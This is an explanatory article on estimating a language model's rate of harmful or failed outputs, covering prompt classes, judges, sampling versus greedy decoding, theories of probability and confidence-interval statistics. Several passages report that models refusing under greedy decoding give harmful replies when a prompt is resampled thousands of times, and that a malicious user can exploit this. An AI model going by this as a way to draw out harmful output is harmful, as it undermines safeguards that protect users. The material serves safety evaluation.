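# Estimating a language model's failure rate from sampled trials or from its weights

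## What a failure rate measures

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth, and the training works most of the time. A model's failure rate is the probability that its output counts as a failure when the prompt is drawn from a specified class. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know this rate, which would have to be very small for the worst kinds of failure.

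One way to find a language model's failure rate is to run the model many times and count the failures. Another is to work it out from the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what the network computes, or from its architecture and training. Researchers disagree about the limits of each method, and some of the disagreement is about the definition of "failure rate", which has more parts than the phrase suggests.

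### The model, the prompts and the judge

At each step the network turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Repeating the step yields a whole reply. A model therefore has no single answer to a prompt, only a probability for every possible answer. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, write this as a function from a prompt $x$ to a distribution over all strings $y$ of $m$ tokens, where

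$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Decoding settings also affect these probabilities. The best known is temperature, which sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high.

The prompt class is a probability distribution $D$ over prompts. It specifies which prompts count and how often each occurs. "Requests for help with fraud" is therefore not yet a prompt class, because averaging over those requests requires knowing how common each one is. The distribution need not be an explicit list. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, a group of people who try to provoke failures, as a process that generates prompts. One can then ask how likely that process is to produce a prompt that causes a failure, even if it has never yet done so.

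The judge is the rule, person or model that labels an output a failure or not. Write $J(x,y) = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a stated policy. A judge's labels can differ widely from that criterion. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2-7B 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases found at least one failure for every request. A second judge, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was, found at least one for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, and the first judge can count such a reply as a failure because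 it contains no refusal phrase, even though it helps nobody. The experiment had no independent human labels, so it doesn't show how accurate the second judge was. But the difference between the two results shows that a failure rate is of little use unless its judge is also reported.

With these parts in place, the query-level risk of a prompt is the probability of a failure on that one prompt, and the failure rate is its average over the class:

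$$Q(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, J(x,y), \qquad R = \sum_x D(x)\, Q(x).$$

The quantity $Q(x)$ goes by several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability.

### Two sources of chance

$R$ accounts for two sources of randomness, which prompt arrives and which output the model then produces. Most safety testing concentrates on the prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators collect varied or adversarial prompts but sample only one or a few outputs for each.

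In principle, greedy decoding removes the second source. It always picks the most likely token, so each prompt has one output, $Q(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and $R$ is the share of prompts whose output fails. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use this setting because only the prompt is left to chance. But greedy decoding is a poor guide to how a model will behave when it runs with sampling. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), greedy decoding was then the dominant setup in robustness research, and it made models look safer than they were.

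Angell and colleagues measured the difference on 313 harmful requests, none of which used trick wording. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9%. A request counts toward the larger percentages even if 9,999 of its replies were harmless, so neither percentage is a failure rate. They indicate that $Q(x)$ was small but above zero for most of the requests on which greedy decoding gave no harmful reply.

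The judge's mistakes could account for some of these failures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would produce a "failure" on about 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for a third model, Olmo-3-7B, after the same number of draws. Unless the judge errs much more often on one model's prose than on another's, most of the Llama result is real.

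Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers that process several users' requests together. The batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which token ranks first. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's output when run on one sequence at a time and on batches of 32. In 16-bit arithmetic, the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the two leading candidates were nearly tied, while in 32-bit arithmetic it never changed.

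One changed token can alter everything after it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated greedy runs of the same model and found that only 12–58% of the responses were identical, but only 1.0–4.3% of the verdicts on whether the model had refused differed. So a little of the second source of chance remains on a shared server, but it affects the judge's labels far less than it affects the text.

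### Two models with the same rate

Suppose two models both have a failure rate of $R = 0.001$. One, the even model, has a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt. The other, the patchy model, always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the rest.

A test that samples one output for each of many fresh prompts cannot distinguish the two models. Each trial fails with probability 0.001 for either model, so any given number of failures is as likely for one as for the other, however long the test runs. Repeated trials on the same prompt do distinguish them.

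| Test | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| One output from each of 1,000 fresh prompts: chance of at least one failure | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 outputs from one randomly chosen prompt: chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Highest query-level risk among 10,000 fresh prompts | 0.1% | 100%, almost certainly |
| Failure rate under greedy decoding | probably near 0 | 0.1% |

A developer who finds the patchy model's bad prompts can block them or train on them, but the even model has no particular prompt to block. A malicious user can make the even model fail by repeating any prompt enough times. Repetition doesn't help with the patchy model, but anyone who learns a bad prompt can make it fail every time. If users start sending the same prompts in different proportions, the even model's failure rate stays at 0.1%, while the patchy model's could move anywhere between 0 and 100%.

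Real models fall between these extremes, and the spread of $Q(x)$ across prompts then decides what repetition does. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* derives both cases for risks that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For $N$ fresh prompts, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) finds that the chance of at least one failure depends only on the average risk $\theta = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$:

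$$1-(1-\theta)^N.$$

For $N$ attempts on one prompt, with $N$ large, it is approximately

$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Two classes with the same average can have very different values of $\alpha$.

If every prompt has a 0.1% risk of failure on each attempt, only about 0.005% of prompts will have produced no failure after 10,000 attempts each. If the risks are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but about 5% of prompts will have produced no failure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the general formulas, in which the share of prompts with no failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts when all prompts have the same risk, but only in proportion to one over the number of attempts when the risks are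 spread evenly from zero up to some maximum.

Measurements show the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average failure rate for a single response stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the risks of individual prompts became far more varied. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models with similar scores on a conventional benchmark could differ more when each prompt was run many times.

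### A fixed number and an impossible sum

Once an evaluator has fixed the weights, decoding settings, prompt class and judge, $R$ is a fixed number, although the measured rate varies from one test to the next. If the judge is a model that samples its verdicts, $J$ becomes the probability that it returns "failure", and $R$ is still fixed. Philosophers dispute whether a propensity is a frequency, a disposition or a trait, but the answer does not change the value of $R$.

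The easy part of the calculation is finding the probability of a single reply, which is the product of its token probabilities. If a reply has 100 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0027%. Given the finished text, the network computes all 100 token probabilities in a single pass, so the reply doesn't have to come up in sampling. Jones and colleagues use this to measure the probability of specific harmful answers with little compute. The result is not perfectly exact, because token probabilities shift slightly with the hardware and the batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the shifts negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

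The trouble is the sum. A failure is hardly ever one particular string. There are countless ways to word a harmful answer, and $Q(x)$ adds up the probabilities of all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, the number of possible replies is

$$100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}.$$

For comparison, the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. The evaluator would also have to repeat the sum for every prompt in the class, and the judge would have to read every reply. Keeping only the likeliest replies does not help much, because if the failures on a prompt have a total probability of one in a million, they may all be among the replies left out.

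Wu and Hilton avoid half of the problem by defining the failure as a single token, so one pass through the network determines whether a given prompt fails. The other half, the sum over prompts, is still too large to compute in full, so they obtained their reference values by running each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion.

### Why very small rates matter

A rate of $10^{-6}$ sounds negligible, and for one user asking one question it nearly is. Over $n$ independent queries from the class, however, the expected number of failures is $nR$, and the chance of at least one is

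$$1-(1-R)^n \approx 1-e^{-nR}.$$

At $R = 10^{-6}$, a million queries produce one failure on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Angell and colleagues use this case, but their approximation gives 1, which is correct for the expected number of failures but too high for the probability of at least one. Three million queries raise that probability to 95%. Users now send language models billions of queries a day, and if a billion of those fell within the class, about 1,000 would fail.

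A test before release is tiny by comparison. Jones and colleagues put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. A model with a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ would get through 1,000 trials without failing 99.9% of the time, and a model a thousand times safer would almost always do the same. A count of zero failures is therefore compatible with a wide range of rates, as any confidence interval would show.

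### What the evaluator can see

An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts to a model and read the replies, as an ordinary chatbot user can. An evaluator with white-box access has the weights, and so can also read and alter the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Some services give intermediate access by returning token probabilities along with the text.

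Counting failures requires only black-box access. Computing the probability of a given string requires the model's token probabilities. Angell and colleagues propose sampling outputs from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, which requires the weights because they make the copy by changing activations.

An evaluator with white-box access has every fact about the model that bears on $R$. Those facts, together with the prompt class and the judge, determine $R$, but computing it may be impractically slow, as factoring a large number can be. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. It still hopes for estimates good enough to catch a model that causes harm deliberately.

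Scholten and colleagues conclude that in practice one can learn about a model's outputs only by sampling them, but they attach a condition: "Without any further knowledge about the distribution". The model's weights, architecture and training are further knowledge. The sampling-based and structural accounts differ on whether the failure rate $R$ must be estimated by counting failures in representative trials or can be derived from facts about the model itself.

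## Whether a propensity is a frequency, a disposition or a trait

That disagreement rests partly on an older one about what a probability is. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has a 0.1% propensity to fail on a class of prompts. If the propensity is a frequency, 0.1% of trials fail in a real or imagined run. If it is a disposition, something about the model and its settings gives each trial a 0.1% chance of failing. If it is a trait, the model has a characteristic, such as recklessness, that can be used to predict how often it will fail. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether probabilities are frequencies or dispositions, while the idea of a trait comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing.

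### The share of failures in a run of trials

The simplest frequency view defines the probability of failure as the share of failures in actual trials. If a model fails on 3 of 2,000 prompts, its failure rate is 0.15%. The philosopher Alan Hájek's verdict on this view, quoted in Steeger's *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (2022), is "good methodology, bad analysis". Counting failures works well as a way to estimate the rate, but as a definition it has odd results. A model that has run once has a failure rate of either 0 or 100%, and a model that nobody has run has no failure rate at all. The share of failures in a finite number of trials is also always a rational number, although probabilities can be irrational.

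The usual fix is hypothetical frequentism, which defines the probability as the limit that the share of failures would approach if the trials went on forever. In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009), Hájek objects, among other things, that this definition depends on claims about an infinite sequence that nobody could observe.

Another problem is that reordering the outcomes of an endless run can change the share of failures it approaches, whereas reordering a finite run never changes its share. If failures and successes alternate endlessly, the share of failures approaches one half. The same outcomes can be listed as one failure, two successes, one failure, two successes, and so on. Neither kind ever runs out, so the new list contains every outcome in the old one, but its share of failures approaches one third.

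Lecture notes from the University of Washington add the practical worry that even a known limit would reveal nothing about a finite sample. A model could fail each of its first million trials and still have a limiting failure rate of zero.

Steeger replies that these objections misunderstand what the limit is for. Scientists often use a limit to describe something finite without believing that the infinite version exists. For example, the ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is $3/r$, which approaches zero as the radius $r$ grows. Zero is therefore a good approximation for a very large sphere, even though no infinite sphere exists. Steeger likewise defines a probability as a limiting value that matches the actual share of outcomes in a finite class to within a stated tolerance. The puzzle about order affects only the infinite sequence, so it is no longer a problem.

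This saves the frequency view, but Steeger concedes that it gives up on explaining randomness and leaves the choice of value partly to convention. The tolerance is also a problem for rare failures. A tolerance of 0.05 may be fine for a coin, but even with a tolerance of 0.001, probabilities of zero and one in a million would describe a nearly perfect record equally well, and that difference matters at the scale of real use.

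### The arrangement that produces the trials

In *The propensity interpretation of probability* (1959), Karl Popper treated probability as a property of the conditions that generate a run of trials, rather than of the run itself. Suppose someone throws a loaded die thousands of times but swaps in a fair die for three of the throws. A six might come up in 25% of the whole run, yet its chance on those three throws is one in six because the die is fair. On Popper's view, a single throw can therefore have a probability of its own, even if nobody ever repeats it.

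Popper also argued that hypothetical frequentists implicitly believe in propensities. According to the University of Washington notes' reconstruction of the argument, a frequentist has to suppose that the frequency would stabilize because of the experiment's physical or chemical properties, which are Popper's generating conditions.

The propensity belongs to the whole arrangement, not just the die. Steeger similarly says that someone who "tosses" a coin by dropping it from a short height may need a different probability from someone who tosses it properly. For a language model, the arrangement includes the weights, the decoding settings, any standing instructions from the developer and whatever process supplies the prompts. Saying that a model has a propensity to fail is therefore a claim about all of these together.

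The main objection to treating a propensity as a disposition is that this names the tendency without measuring it. A lump of lead under the face opposite the six explains why a die often lands on six, but we can't tell from that alone whether it does so 20% or 30% of the time. Saying that a model has a 0.1% propensity to fail also doesn't explain why it fails on 0.1% of prompts.

In some of his writings, Popper linked propensities to measurement by holding that a propensity shows itself as a characteristic frequency over many repetitions. Rosenthal, in *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability*, objects that this needs a guaranteed connection between probabilities and frequencies, which doesn't exist. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure, a 37% chance of failing exactly once and a 26% chance of failing more often.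 The trials are evidence about the propensity, but the frequency of failures in any given run doesn't have to match it.

Still, the objection is weaker where a good theory of the arrangement provides a number for the propensity as well as a name. Steeger cites work by Persi Diaconis and colleagues, who combined a physical analysis of coin tossing with extensive trials and concluded that a tossed coin lands on the side it started from with a probability of about 0.51.

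### A trait inferred from many answers

Psychologists face a version of the same problem, because nobody can observe a person's reasoning ability directly. Item response theory, the standard mathematics of mental testing, treats ability as a hidden number $\theta$ and infers it from answers to many questions, called items. In its common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

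where $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ sets how sharply success rises with ability.

In this formula more of a trait is always better, which suits an ability but not a propensity. For example, someone might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which pay $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, so only moderate risk aversion leads to the best choice, the 50% chance of $30.

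Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, handle this by giving each item a demand interval, with a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Success is likely when the trait lies between them. For the choice above, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion. Their model is called bilogistic because it multiplies two logistic curves:

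$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}, \qquad r=\frac{b_u-b_l}{2}, \qquad a'=a+e^{1/r}-1.$$

The first factor in the numerator is small when the trait is too low, and the second is small when the trait is too high. The denominator makes success certain at the interval's midpoint. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals, which keeps the chance of success close to 50% at both limits. With $a=1$, the chance of choosing well between the three gambles is 100% at $\theta=-1$, 54% at $\theta=1$, 17% at $\theta=2$ and 4% at $\theta=3$. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

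To estimate a model's trait, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues record whether it succeeds on each item ($y_i=1$) or fails ($y_i=0$), and choose the $\theta$ that makes the whole pattern of answers most likely. With $p_i(\theta)$ as the predicted chance of success on item $i$, this is the value that maximises

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i(\theta)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i(\theta))\,\big].$$

They tried this on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge). Each propensity had about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that lack of ability would rarely cause a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned the demand intervals from written rubrics. The team tested twelve models, ten from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1) and two from OpenAI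 (GPT-4o and o1). Each model answered once with no steering instruction and once under each of seven instructions, which ranged from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other.

The estimates mostly moved with the instructions. The correlation between the instructed level and the estimated trait was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only 4 of the 12 for introversion. The scale was meant to run from −3 to 3. Without steering, Llama 3.2's estimated risk aversion was −2.79, close to the reckless end. One estimate for o1 was −13.68 with an error of 393, so the answers barely constrained it.

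The harder test was to predict which of 360 questions from other tasks a given model would get right. Half of the questions could not be answered from the accompanying text. The team trained one classifier on ratings of each question on 18 abilities, and another on those ratings plus one for ultracrepidarianism. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The extra rating usually added 0.02 or 0.03 to scores that averaged a little under 0.7.

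They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exam questions, this time with ratings for three propensities. When the classifier was trained on five benchmarks and predicted results on the sixth, the propensity ratings added 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models ($p=0.0068$). When it was trained on questions from all six, they added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance ($p=0.38$).

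These gains are small, and they are only indirect evidence for the trait, because the added inputs were ratings of the questions and not the models' estimated values of $\theta$. The results suggest that it helps to know which questions call for a propensity, but they don't show that a $\theta$ measured on one test gives the right failure rate on another.

In principle, an evaluator who knew $\theta$ and the demand interval of every prompt could calculate the failure rate by averaging $1-P(\text{success})$ over the prompt class, provided nothing else caused failures. For rare failures, though, the result would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. In the middle of the interval, the formula gives a failure probability of exactly zero because its denominator was chosen to make it so.

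*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, from altruism to psychopathy, with 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote each item with an intended demand interval, and GPT-5.1 then rated the item's interval without seeing the intended one. The intended and rated intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of items and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. Among the fourteen propensities with 420 items each, exact agreement ranged from 6.2% for psychopathy to 62.1% for cooperativeness.

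This checks whether the test materials are consistent, and Romero and colleagues say it does not estimate any system's propensity. Each intended interval also runs to one end of the scale, so no single item tests for both too much and too little of a trait, although testing for both was the reason for having a bilogistic model.

### One prompt, many classes

Whether a propensity is a frequency, a disposition or a trait, a prompt belongs to many classes, and these can have different failure rates. Say a user asks in Portuguese, late in a long conversation, about the safe dose of a painkiller. Suppose the model fails on 0.01% of medical questions, 0.2% of messages in Portuguese and 1% of messages late in long conversations. All three rates are correct, but they can't all be the chance that the model fails on this question. The class of prompts that fit all three descriptions is more relevant,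 but it may have few or no past examples. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between classes the reference class problem.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, splits the reference class problem in two. The metaphysical problem is which rate is the real one. He dissolves it by treating every probability as conditional. A model then has one probability of failure given a medical question and another given a message in Portuguese, and neither is the single true probability. Defining a failure rate relative to a stated prompt class dissolves the problem in the same way. The epistemological problem is which rate to rely on when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that it remains. A developer would presumably want the rate for the prompts that users will send, but nobody knows exactly what those are before release.

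An ideal class would have the same rate however one divided it. The even model from the previous section, with a 0.1% risk on every prompt, meets this standard for any class of prompts, and the patchy model does not. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the data, so no finite amount of data can verify it. According to the same paper, statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem when making many predictions at once, although they cannot solve it for any one individual.

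The individual case is easier for language models than for people in one respect. Narrowing a class of people to one person leaves a single life to observe, but an evaluator can send the same prompt to the same model 10,000 times, with nothing carried over between trials, and estimate the query-level risk. The prompt and settings are a natural place to stop narrowing, but the description can also include the seed. This is the starting number for the pseudorandom number generator that sampling software usually uses to pick tokens, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Specifying the seed therefore fixes the reply, apart from small hardware effects, and its chance of being a failure becomes 0 or 1. The query-level risk is a probability given the prompt and settings but not the seed.

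### What fixes a rate and how anyone finds it

A language model computes explicit token probabilities, which together give the probability of a complete reply. A die contains no such number for how often it will land on six. A reply therefore has a definite probability before anyone runs a trial, even if the model runs only once. This makes the objection that a propensity names a tendency without measuring it much weaker for a single reply.

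The token probabilities a network computes are the actual chances of each token only when a sampler draws tokens according to them and its random numbers are good enough. Under greedy decoding, the network computes the same probabilities for the same text, but the software always picks the most probable token. This fits well with Popper's view that a propensity belongs to the whole experimental arrangement. A frequentist can fairly add that one way to check whether the sampler works is to count what it picks.

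The other novelty is that the structure can be inspected. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, change one part of it and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. The trait $\theta$, by contrast, summarises a pattern of answers, and the bilogistic results do not show whether anything in the network corresponds to it.

What determines a failure rate is therefore a separate question from what evidence one uses to estimate it. The weights, decoding settings, prompt class and judge determine a language model's failure rate, but one can estimate that rate without inspecting the weights. Similarly, a casino that suspects a die is loaded can throw it 10,000 times without cutting it open, even though the bias comes from how its weight is distributed. Steeger, who defends the frequency view, is willing to assign a coin a probability of one half because it is symmetrical. Both the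 disposition view and the frequency view allow estimating a rate by counting trials or by reasoning from structure.

Someone who estimates a failure rate by sampling can accept that the weights help determine it, so that fact does little to support the structural account. The structural account needs a practical method for estimating the rate from the weights, such as the deductive one that the Alignment Research Center hopes to develop. The sampling-based account depends on the counted trials being representative of the ones that nobody ran, whether or not a failure rate is a frequency.

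## Estimating the rate from sampled trials

An evaluator can estimate a failure rate by counting failures while knowing almost nothing about the model. In naive sampling, the evaluator draws prompts from the class, runs the model on each, applies the judge and reports the share of outputs that fail. This works through an ordinary interface and covers whatever sits behind it, including any filters the developer has added. Outsiders can repeat it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the same 100 simulated scenarios without detailed information about how the companies had trained them (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*).

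The error of the estimate also has a limit that holds for every architecture. If $R$ is the failure rate and $\hat R$ is the share of failures in $n$ independent trials, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 trials, the estimate is off by two percentage points or more at most 0.07% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the network or on the number of possible prompts or replies. The $10^{500}$ possible replies that rule out an exact sum therefore don't increase the number of trials needed, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample in a bigger country. A structural estimate is only as good as the theory behind it, whereas this limit holds as long as the trials are independent draws from the class and the judge is right.

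But an error of two percentage points is far too large when the failure rate is one in 10,000. Rare failures need finer statistics.

### Limits on a count

When the trials are independent, the number of failures $X$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}R^x(1-R)^{n-x}.$$

The estimate $\hat R = x/n$ is correct on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. The usual textbook interval, which relies on the normal curve, is

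$$\hat R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat R(1-\hat R)/n}.$$

The usual 95% interval, the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well with dozens of failures and badly with a handful. After 3 failures in 2,000 trials it runs from −0.02% to 0.32%, and after no failures it shrinks to a single point at zero. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 37% of tests with 1,000 trials produce no failures, so the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time instead of 95%.

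The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published an exact alternative in 1934. Its upper limit $R_U$ is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit $R_L$ is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one would have that probability:

$$P(X\le x \mid R_U)=0.025, \qquad P(X\ge x \mid R_L)=0.025.$$

For 3 failures in 2,000 trials, the exact interval is 0.03% to 0.44%, so the normal approximation's upper limit was about a quarter too low. The exact interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is. It is usually somewhat wider than necessary because failure counts are whole numbers.

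With no failures at all, the upper limit has a simple form. A model with rate $R$ gets through $n$ trials cleanly with probability $(1-R)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$R_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3%, which is 3,000 times higher than a rate of one in a million. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit after a clean run is higher, at about $3.7/n$.

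### How many trials a rare failure takes

An evaluator often wants the rate to within some fraction of itself, such as 10%. The standard error divided by the rate is $\sqrt{(1-R)/(nR)}$, and setting this equal to $r$ gives

$$n=\frac{1-R}{R\,r^2}.$$

Estimating a rate of $10^{-4}$ with a standard error of 10% of the rate therefore takes 999,900 trials, or about a million. A 95% interval of plus or minus 10% of the rate would take about 3.8 million.

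| True rate | Trials for a standard error of 10% of the rate | Clean trials for a 95% upper bound at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 999,900 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | about 100 million | about 3 million |

Establishing the bound in the last column takes fewer trials than estimating the rate, but a model is likely to complete them without a failure only if its failure rate is well below the bound. A model whose rate is exactly 0.01% completes 29,956 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. A model with a tenth of that rate does so 74% of the time.

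For rare failures, the formula for $n$ amounts to collecting $1/r^2$ failures, which is 100 for a precision of 10% and 25 for 20%. An evaluator who doesn't know the rate in advance, and so cannot calculate $n$, can continue sampling until the hundredth failure. The estimate $x/n$ then runs slightly high, and $(x-1)/(n-1)$ corrects it. Checking after every batch and stopping as soon as the result looks good invalidates the intervals above, because the test is then more likely to end on a lucky run. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool for tests of adjustable length that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

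Whether a million trials is a lot depends on how long each trial is. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million replies per model. Järviniemi and colleagues tested agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. They ran each model 200 to 500 times, with up to 200 turns per run. Even if a model never fails in 500 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%.

### More prompts or more outputs

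Those 3.13 million replies came from only 313 prompts, and replies to the same prompt are not independent trials of the prompt class. Suppose an evaluator draws $m$ prompts and takes $k$ outputs from each. On a prompt with query-level risk $Q$, the share of failures among the $k$ outputs has an average of $Q$ and a variance of $Q(1-Q)/k$. The risk $Q$ also varies from prompt to prompt. Adding these two kinds of variation and averaging over $m$ independent prompts gives

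$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{m}+\frac{E[Q(1-Q)]}{mk}.$$

Taking more outputs per prompt reduces $E[Q(1-Q)]/(mk)$ but not $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/m$. Even with unlimited outputs per prompt, the evaluator would know the exact risk of the $m$ sampled prompts but would not have measured the risk of any other prompt.

The even model has a 0.1% risk of failure on every prompt, while the patchy model always fails on one prompt in 1,000. If an evaluator samples one output for each of 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.03 percentage points for either model. If the evaluator instead samples 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts, the standard error is the same for the even model but ten times larger for the patchy model. There is also a 90% chance that the patchy model fails on none of the 100 prompts, in which case all 10,000 outputs are harmless. An evaluator who treated those outputs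 as independent would apply the rule of three and report an upper bound of 0.03%, less than a third of the true rate.

A single number summarises where a model lies between these extremes. The intraclass correlation,

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{R(1-R)},$$

is 0 for the even model and 1 for the patchy one. The $mk$ outputs are worth

$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent trials, which can never exceed $m/\rho$. With $\rho=0.2$, for example, 100 outputs from each of 100 prompts are worth about 480 independent trials, not 10,000.

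For a fixed number of outputs, then, one output per prompt is always at least as good as any other plan for estimating $R$. Repeats make sense when writing a new prompt takes much more time or money than sampling another output. If it takes $c$ times as much, the best number of outputs per prompt is about $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$, which is about 7 when $c=20$ and $\rho=0.3$. Repeats are also the only way to learn how $Q$ varies, and therefore to estimate $\rho$.

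All of this assumes that the $m$ prompts represent a larger class. If a benchmark's 100 prompts are the whole class, $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/m$ drops out, and repeated sampling of each prompt reduces the remaining error. The result is then a failure rate for those 100 prompts only. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on the company's production benchmarks do not represent average traffic, because the company built them from cases that its models were getting wrong. Sampling more outputs from the same prompts would not make those rates representative.

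### Mistakes by the judge

So far the judge has been perfect. Suppose instead that it catches 90% of real failures, which is its sensitivity $s$, and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, which is its false-positive rate $f$. Most people would call that a good judge. If the true failure rate is $10^{-4}$, the rate of flags is

$$q = sR+f(1-R) = 0.9\times10^{-4}+10^{-3}\times0.9999\approx1.09\times10^{-3}.$$

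That is almost eleven times the true rate. In a million outputs the judge flags about 1,090, of which 90 are real failures, so only 8% of the flags are correct. Running more trials makes the estimate of $q$ more precise but does not bring it closer to $R$.

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978, solves the equation for $R$:

$$\hat R=\frac{\hat q-f}{s-f}.$$

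With the numbers above, the correction gives the correct rate, $10^{-4}$. But it subtracts two nearly equal quantities, so a small error in $f$ causes a large error in the result. If the evaluator believes the false-positive rate is 0.11% when it is 0.10%, the corrected failure rate comes out below zero. To know $R$ to within about 10%, the evaluator has to know $f$ to within about 1%. By the sample-size formula, that takes around ten million outputs known to be harmless, which makes measuring the judge's error rate a bigger job than the original test.

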